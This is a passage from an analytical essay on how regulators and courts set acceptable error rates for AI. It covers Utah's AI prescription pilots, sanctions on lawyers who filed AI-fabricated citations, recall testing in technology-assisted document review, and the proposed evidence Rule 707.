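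The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and complained in a footnote that such letters should result from public meetings.

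This was a good answer for the first phase, but the board was worried about the later ones. For those, the officials wrote that they could cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met". The contract set no agreement rate, so the officials would decide whether Doctronic had met the benchmarks.

Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, defends its authority in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* by saying that the Department of Commerce decides who may do what in medicine "all the time". The Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes most of the opposition to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an economic interest, but so does Doctronic. Physicians are the right people to judge whether a missing kidney test is dangerous. But deciding how many such misses to accept in return for faster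 renewals is a value judgement, and a medical licence gives no special authority to make it. A state office that makes this judgement should at least publish the number it has chosen.

The board's letter appears to have had some effect. The office set up a joint working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches). In its May memorandum, it proposed extra screening questions and regular physician visits for patients on blood thinners, citing concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. It also told Doctronic to delete a clause from its terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

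The FDA could have set a national limit on errors, as it does when it authorises a diagnostic device, but it has mostly not intervened. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot and was committed to encouraging innovation while prioritising safety. Doctronic regards its software as practising medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah's contract requires the company to obtain any federal permits it needs, and the state office insists that its pilots do not limit the FDA's powers.

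### The pilots in autumn 2026

Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and it needed a new decision from the office to continue. About seven months after the launch, physicians were still reviewing every renewal. By October the office also listed pilots by Legion, August AI (renewals), Expect Fitness (physical therapy) and Nolla Health (acne). Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

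Nolla's system goes further than the others because it diagnoses acne from a face scan and issues a first prescription. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes its stages. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 patients after that, a physician reviews each case within about a week of the prescription. Physicians then check a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the software referred to a human. To advance to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

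The gate is lower than Legion's although the software does more. This is defensible because the system may prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away minors, pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne. But 100 patients is a very small sample. Five disagreements would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%, and zero serious adverse events would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The pilot's first stage therefore could not show that serious harm is rare, so the case for accepting such weak evidence for an acne cream rests on decades of experience with the drugs.

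## Fabricated citations: how courts punish errors after filing

Courts hold lawyers responsible for AI errors instead of testing AI research tools before lawyers use them or setting an error rate the tools must meet. A lawyer who signs a brief answers for every case it cites, whether the citation came from ChatGPT, a legal database or a junior colleague. Fabricated citations, which refer to cases or quotations that do not exist, have caused the most trouble. Judges accept no fabricated citations from a lawyer who did not check, but they can punish one only after someone notices it.

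### What a signature certifies

American and English judges rely heavily on earlier decisions, so the strength of a lawyer's argument depends on the decisions that support it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies by signing that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, as far as they know after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule also covers people who represent themselves.

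Lawyers have a duty to check their citations, but courts do not always punish them for getting one wrong. In January 2026 a federal judge in California refused to sanction a lawyer who had cited a non-existent criminal case, because the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law and had been neither reckless nor dishonest. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin has kept since 2023, lists the decision.

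A tolerance of zero makes sense for fabricated citations because a lawyer can usually look up a case in a minute or two and get a definite answer. It would make no sense for a sepsis alert, since no nurse can look up whether a patient has sepsis. Checking citations is worthwhile even if the tool rarely invents them. Suppose a tool invents 1% of its citations and a brief contains 27. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one fake is 1 − 0.99^27, or 24%. To bring that chance below 1%, the tool would have to invent fewer than one citation in about 2,700.

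### From a fine to disqualification

In the best-known early case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for helpful decisions, and Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief in March 2023 after reading it for style. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases it cited. The judge couldn't find them either and ordered copies. The two lawyers sent him excerpts of opinions that ChatGPT had also made up. Schwartz had already failed to find one of the cases, but he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access.

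In *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), the judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". Because he had raised sanctions himself, he could impose them only if he found bad faith. He found it mainly because, after Avianca's warning, the lawyers stood by the fake cases and misled him about their research. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, as Charlotin records.

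Two years later, in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to a second law firm, which copied the research into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the research. The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed to handle part of the case. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. When Wilner asked about two citations he could not find, the lawyers removed them and sent a new version without mentioning AI. That version still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

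Wilner found the invented decisions persuasive and almost used them in an order, which he called "scarier" than being misled. He threw out the briefs and made the two firms pay $31,100, with $26,100 for his own time and $5,000 towards the other side's fees. The lawyers had apologised sincerely, so he punished none of them individually. He also denied their client, Jackie Lacey, the documents she had asked for, although he accepted that she was not at fault.

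In England, the leading decision is the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). According to Mosby's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough*, the barrister in *Ayinde* had cited several non-existent cases in a claim against a London council and could not explain to the court's satisfaction where they came from. Another judge had already considered making the lawyers pay the costs they had wasted. Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025) explains that the later hearing focused on contempt of court, which can lead to prison. The judges decided against contempt proceedings but referred the lawyers to their professional regulators and issued guidance for the whole profession.

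Seven weeks after *Ayinde*, an Alabama judge imposed penalties harsher than a fine. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the firm Butler Snow, was defending the former head of the state's prisons and had added five citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. The prisoner's lawyers noticed, and Reeves and his colleagues admitted the mistake within days. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama still removed Reeves and two colleagues from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. The two colleagues had not known that Reeves used AI, but one had signed and filed the motions, the other had let his name appear on them, and neither had checked the citations.

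The firm pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this "pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanction for it, because doing so would tempt lawyers who feel sure of their conclusions to skip checking their citations. Rule 11 does not apply to motions about discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, so she had to use the court's inherent authority, which requires something close to bad faith. Reeves met that standard because his firm had warned its lawyers in June 2023 about invented material and required them to check AI research by traditional methods. The same policy helped the firm, which she did not sanction.

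### Heavier penalties, but not for everyone

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, led to the largest sum. Over five months the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs with 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* reports that when the fakes came to light, the lawyers did not explain themselves and offered only to file a correction if the other side pursued sanctions. One of their clients may also have helped to produce the fakes, so in December 2025 the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. He fined the lead lawyer under a formula from a state appeals court, $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation:

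15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500

The other side's legal fees brought the total to about $110,000. A penalty per fabricated citation is the closest any of these courts came to a numerical standard, but unlike a medical pass mark, it applies from the first error.

In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each in a dispute over a city fireworks show. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) lists more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, not counting typos and sloppy references. The court had asked the lawyers for copies of the cited cases and an explanation of how they had checked them. They refused, arguing that the request was void because a clerk had signed it. The court also ordered them to pay the city's legal fees for three appeals, plus double costs. Bush wrote that the fines were this large partly because of the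 number of appeals and partly because smaller fines had not stopped other lawyers.

The $30,000 in sanctions partly reflected the two lawyers' past trouble for dishonesty, which Judge Bush counted against them. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the judges did not find that AI had produced the fake citations. They considered the source irrelevant because a lawyer must read and verify every citation.

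The Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended the Cleveland lawyer Arleesha Wilson on November 24, 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city. When a federal judge asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and she admitted using AI only when he questioned her at a hearing. He fined her $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by March 2026. The court also based the suspension on her work for other clients, including a couple who had won $625,000 from her for malpractice.

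Most lawyers face much lighter penalties than this. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's database in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. In Delaware, a judge fined two lawyers $3,000 and spared a third who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

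How a lawyer responds after being caught often matters more than the number of fake citations. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers in *Mata* had confessed early, and two federal appeals courts made similar remarks in 2026 when they imposed fines of $2,500. In another Oregon case, a firm that had cited two fake cases acknowledged them promptly, took its own corrective steps and received no sanction. Courts have good reason to reward honesty, because it spares everyone an investigation. But rewarding it also means that the size of a penalty is a poor measure of how serious the original error was.

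### Catching the other side's fakes

Opposing lawyers exposed the fake citations in *Mata* and *Johnson*, and a footnote in the city's brief prompted the inquiry in *Whiting*. Judges increasingly expect opposing lawyers to catch these errors. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a September 2025 California decision. The court fined one lawyer $10,000 for fabricated material but refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed it. Two months later, a Minnesota judge wrote that courts should not be the "last line of defense" against fictional cases.

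In a California dispute over shared custody of a dog, one lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer did not notice they were fake and copied them into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The opposing lawyer's client then appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that the client had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

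In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi removed four lawyers from a dispute over legal fees after both sides filed briefs with AI-generated mistakes, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate is a "slippery slope". He has a point about fairness, since the innocent side's client pays for the extra checking. But lawyers are supposed to read the cases their opponents rely on anyway, and an opponent motivated to find mistakes is a better check than a tired colleague. Courts can also make the offender pay for the checking, which is easier to defend than punishing lawyers for missing someone else's fabricated citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay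 $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

### Why the case count is not an error rate

Charlotin's database has grown quickly. It held 116 cases when Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, described it in May 2025. It had 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 10, 2026, of which 1,492 came from the United States. Among the American entries, Vaquill AI counted 4 involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 (about 17 a month) and 361 in 2026 as of October (about 39 a month).

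These figures do not measure how often lawyers who use AI file fake citations. A fake enters the database only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision or hears about it. Each step has probably become more likely since 2023. Some entries are only warnings, and a few concern AI use that the court never confirmed. Above all, nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If they filed four times as many in 2026 as in 2025, recorded cases per filing fell by almost half, even though the total more than doubled.

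The missing denominator also makes it hard to say who is most at risk. Stanford CIS examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that the cases overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 64 of the cases and the defendant in 35. Small firms may have fewer people to check a brief, or they may simply use AI more. *Lacey* and *Johnson* both involved large firms.

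### How often research tools are wrong

In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University measured the error rates of AI tools sold to lawyers by putting questions to them and checking the answers. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of real legal documents and write an answer based on the results. The tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes, although some vendors had suggested that retrieval would eliminate hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a real source that did not support it, so these rates are not comparable with the share of citations that a tool invents.

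The products and their language models have changed a great deal since then, so the Stanford figures are now mainly of historical interest. More recent court records show that errors still occur, but not how often. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit decided *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. The judges warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

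AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Charlotin's data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. The data are weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the 587 entries for American lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a related model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. If lawyers do far more research with ChatGPT than with the specialised products, these numbers could even mean that the specialised products are less reliable.

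### Do sanctions deter?

Manasco argued in *Johnson* that fines and embarrassment do not work, because if they did, there would be fewer cases to cite. 1819 News' *Federal judge sanctions three Butler Snow attorneys over AI generated hallucination* quotes the passage, and Bush reasoned similarly in *Whiting*. The rising count shows that fines have not stopped the problem, but they may still have reduced it, because lawyers now use AI much more and might have filed many more fakes without any sanctions.

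One of Manasco's aims was to make unchecked AI research "unprofitable". Suppose checking a brief costs a lawyer $900 in time and the penalty for a fake citation is $3,000, the median. A lawyer who cared only about money would check only if the chance of being caught with a fake was above 900 / 3,000, or 30%. With a penalty of $110,000, that threshold drops below 1%. Disqualification and suspension threaten a lawyer's future income and are probably stronger deterrents than either penalty. They also deter lawyers who, like Wilson, don't pay fines.

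However, larger penalties deter only people who see the risk. Schwartz testified that it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. The lawyers at the second firm in *Lacey* did not know that their colleague had used AI, and neither did the lawyer who signed the motions in *Johnson*, who usually did not check citations that his supervisors added. For lawyers like these, a law firm's rule that someone must check every citation before filing would probably do more than another large fine. Butler Snow adopted such a rule after *Johnson*.

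Reeves's conduct is harder to explain because he knew his firm's policy and ignored it. Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on the American Bar Association's AI task force, told AFP that many lawyers still do not understand the technology's limits, and Charlotin's data suggest that time pressure makes the problem worse. A lawyer with an hour left before a deadline may well take a risk that later seems foolish.

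### People without lawyers

Most of the American entries in the database, 885 of 1,492, involve people who represent themselves. The threat of sanctions works badly on them because they have no licence to lose, often cannot afford a legal database and may not know that chatbots invent cases. Judges seem to recognise this. Of the 28 decisions about such people that Charlotin lists worldwide from January 9 to 23, 2026, 16 ended in a warning and five recorded no outcome. Among the other seven, one person had to pay $500, another had filings struck out, and a Texas judge recommended dismissing a third person's case for good.

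A warning comes too late to help a self-represented litigant whose argument rested on cases that do not exist. The judge will ignore the argument, and the litigant may never learn whether real cases would have supported it. Lawyers in the same position can often find replacements, as Butler Snow did. Leniency is fair to people who could not have known better, but it doesn't help their opponents, who still have to spend time and money looking for the fake cases. Self-represented litigants need a reliable source of law or an easy way to check citations before they file.

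### Certificates and automatic checks

Some courts have tried to prevent fabricated citations by making lawyers certify that they have checked the authorities they cite. UNC Law Library reports that one state changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. Among federal appeals courts, the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one sanctioned firm in June 2026, and the Fifth Circuit considered requiring certification from all filers but decided against it.

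A certificate adds little to the law, since a lawyer who signs a filing under Rule 11 already makes much the same promise. It might remind a lawyer who had forgotten, and would make ignorance harder to claim afterwards. But a lawyer in a hurry can sign a second statement as carelessly as the first. The lawyer who filed the motions in *Johnson* told the judge he understood his signature to mean that he had verified their contents.

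Software can look up each citation in a database of real decisions and search the decision's text for each quotation. This relies less on anyone's diligence than a manual check does. The table compares these two steps with reading the case.

| Error | Looking up the citation | Searching for the quotation | Reading the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
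| Real case that does not support the argument | Misses it | Misses it | Usually finds it |

The two automatic steps could have caught all 23 fakes in *Couvrette*. The software has to match a case's name as well as its number, because an invented case often has a real case's number. It can also wrongly flag real but unpublished decisions, but each takes only a few minutes to check. A fake that reaches a judge is a worse problem, so the software should flag anything doubtful.

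Catching the type of error in the last row of the table still takes a careful reader. In *Whiting*, the lawyers cited a real case, *Jones v. Hamilton County*, for the rule that people without lawyers are exempt from a certain type of sanction, but the court in *Jones* had upheld that sanction.

Charlotin built a checker that found at least two fake citations in a Kansas filing that the court had not checked for them. He told AFP that he cannot guarantee it is error-free. Even so, a court that ran such a check on every filing would probably prevent more harm than one that collected certificates. The check would treat lawyers and people without lawyers alike, and it would catch most invented cases before an opponent had to respond to them.

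Lawyers who check their own filings must check the final version. AFP describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a draft with the chatbot Claude. His law clerk found fabricated quotations in it, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

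## Document searches and machine evidence: the errors courts accept in litigation

Judges routinely approve document searches that miss a fifth or more of the relevant documents, although they punish lawyers for citing a single invented case. The two sides often agree in advance on how to measure the misses, and sometimes on a target. For trial evidence, by contrast, American judges have considered the error rates of scientific methods since 1993 but have not set a general limit, and the committee that drafts their evidence rules has not yet settled on a rule for AI output.

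### Training the software

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may have to search millions of emails, and paying lawyers to read them all could cost more than the case is worth. In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers read some of the documents and software predicts which of the others are relevant.

The lawyers first mark a set of documents as relevant or not. The software learns which words and phrases distinguish the two groups and scores every unread document. In older systems, the lawyers trained the software over several rounds and then chose a cut-off score. In a newer approach called continuous active learning, they keep reading the highest-scoring documents while the software updates its scores, and they stop when new batches contain few relevant documents.

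The side asking for documents cares most about recall, the share of relevant documents that the search finds. The side doing the search also cares about precision, the lawyers' name for positive predictive value, because that side pays people to read the irrelevant documents the search returns.

### Sampling the discarded pile

Nobody knows how many relevant documents a collection contains, so lawyers have to estimate recall from samples. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the documents the search discarded. The elusion rate is the share of these that are relevant.

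Suppose two companies each have a million documents. For each company, the software sends 100,000 documents to lawyers and discards the other 900,000. The lawyers then read 2,000 of the discarded ones.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample of 2,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Elusion rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Estimated relevant documents missed | 18,000 | 4,500 |
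| Estimated recall | 60,000 / 78,000 = 77% | 6,000 / 10,500 = 57% |
| 95% confidence interval for recall | about 71–82% | about 42–74% |

Company B's search was worse than Company A's, even though its elusion rate was four times lower. Company B had few relevant documents to begin with, so the ones it missed were a tiny share of its huge discarded pile but a large share of what it should have found. Under a protocol that limits only the elusion rate, Company B would pass and Company A might fail.

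Even a small percentage of missed documents can be a large number. Biomet, which patients were suing over its hip implants, used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before it applied predictive software. Its sampling suggested that 0.55% to 1.33% of the excluded documents were relevant, or roughly 86,000 to 207,000 documents. The patients' lawyers wanted Biomet to start again and use the software earlier. In 2013 Judge Robert Miller refused, because the extra search could cost a million dollars or more and he expected it to find comparatively few relevant documents.

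The table's figures also rest on the assumption that the lawyers judged every document correctly. A senior lawyer can check this by rereading samples of the documents marked relevant and irrelevant. Suppose 10% of the 60,000 documents that Company A's lawyers marked relevant are irrelevant, and 5% of the 40,000 they rejected are relevant. The search then found 54,000 relevant documents, the lawyers wrongly rejected 2,000 and the software discarded 18,000, so recall is 54,000 / 74,000, or 73%.

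### How much recall is enough?

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) was the first well-known American ruling to approve technology-assisted review (TAR). Women working in public relations had accused their employer of sex discrimination, and the defendants had about three million emails. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved a protocol under which the defendants' lawyers would train the software on a random sample of 2,399 documents and other examples, correct it over seven rounds, and then check another 2,399 of the documents it had rejected.

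The sample size comes from a standard formula for estimating a percentage to within two points at 95% confidence. Because the discarded pile was so large, even a small error in that percentage could mean thousands of documents. If 24 of the 2,399 documents sampled from the pile had been relevant, the best estimate would have been about 30,000 missed documents, give or take 12,000.

Peck set no minimum recall, but he refused to let the employer decide in advance to stop after the top 40,000 documents, which it expected to cost $200,000 to review. He wanted to see the results first, since a cheap stopping point might miss many important documents. He reasoned that the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require a reasonable inquiry rather than a perfect one, with the search limited to what is proportionate to the needs of the case.

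In 2015 Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that it was now "black letter law" that courts would let a party use TAR if it wanted to. He again set no recall figure. He warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or human reading, because parties would then avoid it for fear of expensive arguments about its accuracy. A year later, in *Hyles v. New York City*, he refused to force the city to use TAR, although he thought it generally worked better than keywords, because a search only had to be reasonable, even if a better one was available.

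The most detailed standard comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, in which buyers accused chicken producers of fixing prices. The court's January 2018 order, which its special master Maura Grossman helped prepare, described how to test a search. For a TAR process with human review, a lawyer who knew the subject would reread 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded, without knowing which group each came from. This prevents the problem in Utah's prescription pilot, where physicians saw the AI's recommendation before giving their own opinion.

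Under the order, a recall of around 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review. A search with somewhat lower recall could still be adequate, and one with higher recall could be inadequate, depending on how many documents it had missed and what they contained. Recall alone is not enough because it counts every document equally. Missing 20,000 copies of a weekly price list does less harm than missing a single email in which two executives agree on a price.

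Some parties have proposed a fixed target. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a Virginia case about collapsed aircraft hangars, the hangars' owners proposed in 2012 to aim for 75% recall. The judge allowed it over their opponents' objections, and the owners later reported recall of about 81%.

These figures are lower than the 90% that the FDA requires for melanoma, but human review, the alternative to TAR, also misses many relevant documents. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a search of about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. In 2011 Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared the best TAR results from a research competition with human reviewers who had read every document. Average recall was 77% for TAR and 59% for the humans. Because the comparison used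 only the best TAR results, an ordinary law firm might not do as well. Still, a court that insisted on 95% recall would be requiring much more of software than people achieved in either study.

### Validating generative AI review

Lawyers have begun to use generative AI for the same job. They describe in a prompt what makes a document relevant, instead of training software on thousands of marked documents. The model then classifies each document and can give a reason, so a lawyer who disagrees can often see which instruction caused the problem.

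The sampling tests work just as well here, since they compare results with a lawyer's judgement, however the software reached them. Relativity, a large supplier of review software, built this approach into its generative tool in 2025. Lawyers mark a sample of documents, and the software compares their decisions with the model's to calculate recall, precision and elusion.

Lawyers usually try a prompt on a small set of documents, look at the mistakes and rewrite it. The main new risk is that they will then measure recall on that same set and report a figure that is too high. As in the IDx-DR trial, they need to lock the prompt and the model version before testing them on a fresh sample. If the supplier updates the model halfway through a review, they would need to test again. Parties usually exchange their validation results privately, so outsiders have little evidence of how well these tools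 perform in real lawsuits.

### Daubert's error rate without a limit

The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* also argued that Peck should have tested the software under *Daubert*, the Supreme Court's leading decision on scientific evidence. Peck replied that *Daubert* concerns what experts may tell a jury, not how a party looks for its documents. Using a program instead of a person to find an email does not affect the email's authenticity.

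In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that a federal judge must check that an expert's method is reliable before the jury hears the result. The judge should normally consider whether the method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether standards control its use, whether experts generally accept it, and its "known or potential rate of error". The court called the inquiry flexible and set no maximum error rate. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it added that trial judges have latitude to decide which of these factors matter in a given case.

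Statistically, it makes sense to set different maximum error rates for different uses because, as in disease screening, the value of a positive result depends on who is tested. If face recognition software wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, a match with a man the police already suspect for other reasons is strong evidence. But a search of a million driving licence photographs should produce about 1,000 false matches, so a match alone proves almost nothing.

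Evidence also doesn't have to prove a case by itself. A witness who says they saw a red car leave the scene may be mistaken, but the jury can weigh the testimony with everything else. If judges excluded every method that was wrong more than one time in 20, they would lose evidence that is useful alongside other evidence, while juries would still hear eyewitnesses whose error rates nobody has measured.

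Such flexibility lets a judge mention the error rate and then ignore it. In notes to a 2023 amendment of Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, the rules committee advised judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, and advised forensic experts not to claim 100% certainty. A judge who has the estimate must still decide whether the rate is low enough.

### A 5% ceiling for false matches

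*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, proposed a limit on false matches for methods that compare features, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets, to decide whether two samples have the same source. The council wrote that the rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps considerably lower depending on how investigators would use the method. Examiners had to demonstrate such a rate in "black-box" studies, in which they judge samples whose true source the researchers know.

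The council also wanted juries to hear the upper confidence bound as well as the measured rate. For fingerprints, it relied on two studies:

| | FBI-sponsored study | Miami-Dade study |
|---|---|---|
| False matches among conclusive answers | 6 of 3,628 | 42 of 995 |
| Measured rate | 1 in 604 | 1 in 24 |
| Upper bound | 1 in 306 | 1 in 18 |

The upper bound in the Miami-Dade study is about 5.6%, yet the council accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method, so it cannot have meant that every study had to rule out a rate of 5%. Some of the false matches in Miami may have been clerical errors, and without them the upper bound falls to 1 in 73, or about 1.4%. But a false match can do a defendant the same harm whether the examiner misread the print or recorded the wrong answer.

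For firearms, the council found only one properly designed study and considered that too few. Examiners in that study compared 2,178 pairs of samples from different guns, wrongly declared 22 matches, and called 735 pairs inconclusive. The error rate is 1.0% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 1.5% if they are excluded, and about 35% if they count as errors. The council used 1.5%, with an upper bound of 2.2%. Counting inconclusive answers as errors seems unfair, since an examiner who declines to answer has not accused anyone. But if they don't count as errors, an examiner could keep the error rate low by avoiding every hard comparison. A limit of 5% would mean little without a rule for counting inconclusive answers.

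The US Department of Justice rejected the proposal at once. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that existing legal standards rested on sound science and that the department would not adopt the recommendations on admissibility. In a longer reply in January 2021, the department disputed that black-box studies were the only way to validate a method or establish its error rate. It had a point that scientists can learn about a method in several ways, but it relies on these methods to win convictions and did not offer a different limit on false matches.

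Judges have sometimes limited what an expert may claim. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms examiner should not have told the jury without qualification that bullets came from a particular gun. The examiner could have testified only that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun. This approach avoids setting an acceptable error rate, but it leaves jurors to guess how many other guns could have left consistent marks.

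### Proposed Rule 707

AI adds a further problem because a party may present a machine's conclusion without calling an expert. For example, a police officer might run a face recognition program and report the match without knowing how the program works. Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, and the officer does not claim to be one.

Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in May 2025 the federal courts' advisory committee on evidence voted 8–1, with the Justice Department dissenting, to publish a draft rule meant to close this gap. Under proposed Rule 707, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert had to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if Rule 702 would have applied to the same opinion from a witness. One of the committee's examples of such evidence was an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The proposed rule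 exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments."

The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, pointed out that the term, taken literally, includes any computer printout. It argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* that the draft would probably encourage unreliable evidence. This is plausible, since a rule explaining how to present AI output without an expert might prompt lawyers to save money by not hiring one.

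Others saw no need for proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department predicted in a letter that it would "create problems where few problems currently exist", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707* because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

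The redundancy objection is the weakest of these. Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but the difficult cases have no expert. An existing rule, 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process "produces an accurate result", but the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to believe that it does.

Some commenters wanted a separate standard for machines. One witness at the January 15 hearing objected that Rule 707 would make judges translate requirements written for human experts into "the world of machines, models and algorithms" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet*, 2026). The committee responded to such proposals by saying that a separate standard would subject the same AI output to one test with an expert present and another without.

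### "A low rate of error"

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. Furman (2026), the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that members had redrafted the rule but wanted technical experts to examine the new version before they asked for more public comments. In the report, which went to its parent body, the Standing Committee, for the June 3–4 meeting, the committee requested action on several other evidence rules but included Rule 707 only for information.

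The new draft replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 statute. It keeps the reliability requirements and adds that the other side must have reasonable notice. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

The committee's draft note to the rule describes what that other proof might be, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". The note contains no number. It advises judges to consider whether:

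- the training data represent the population involved in the case;
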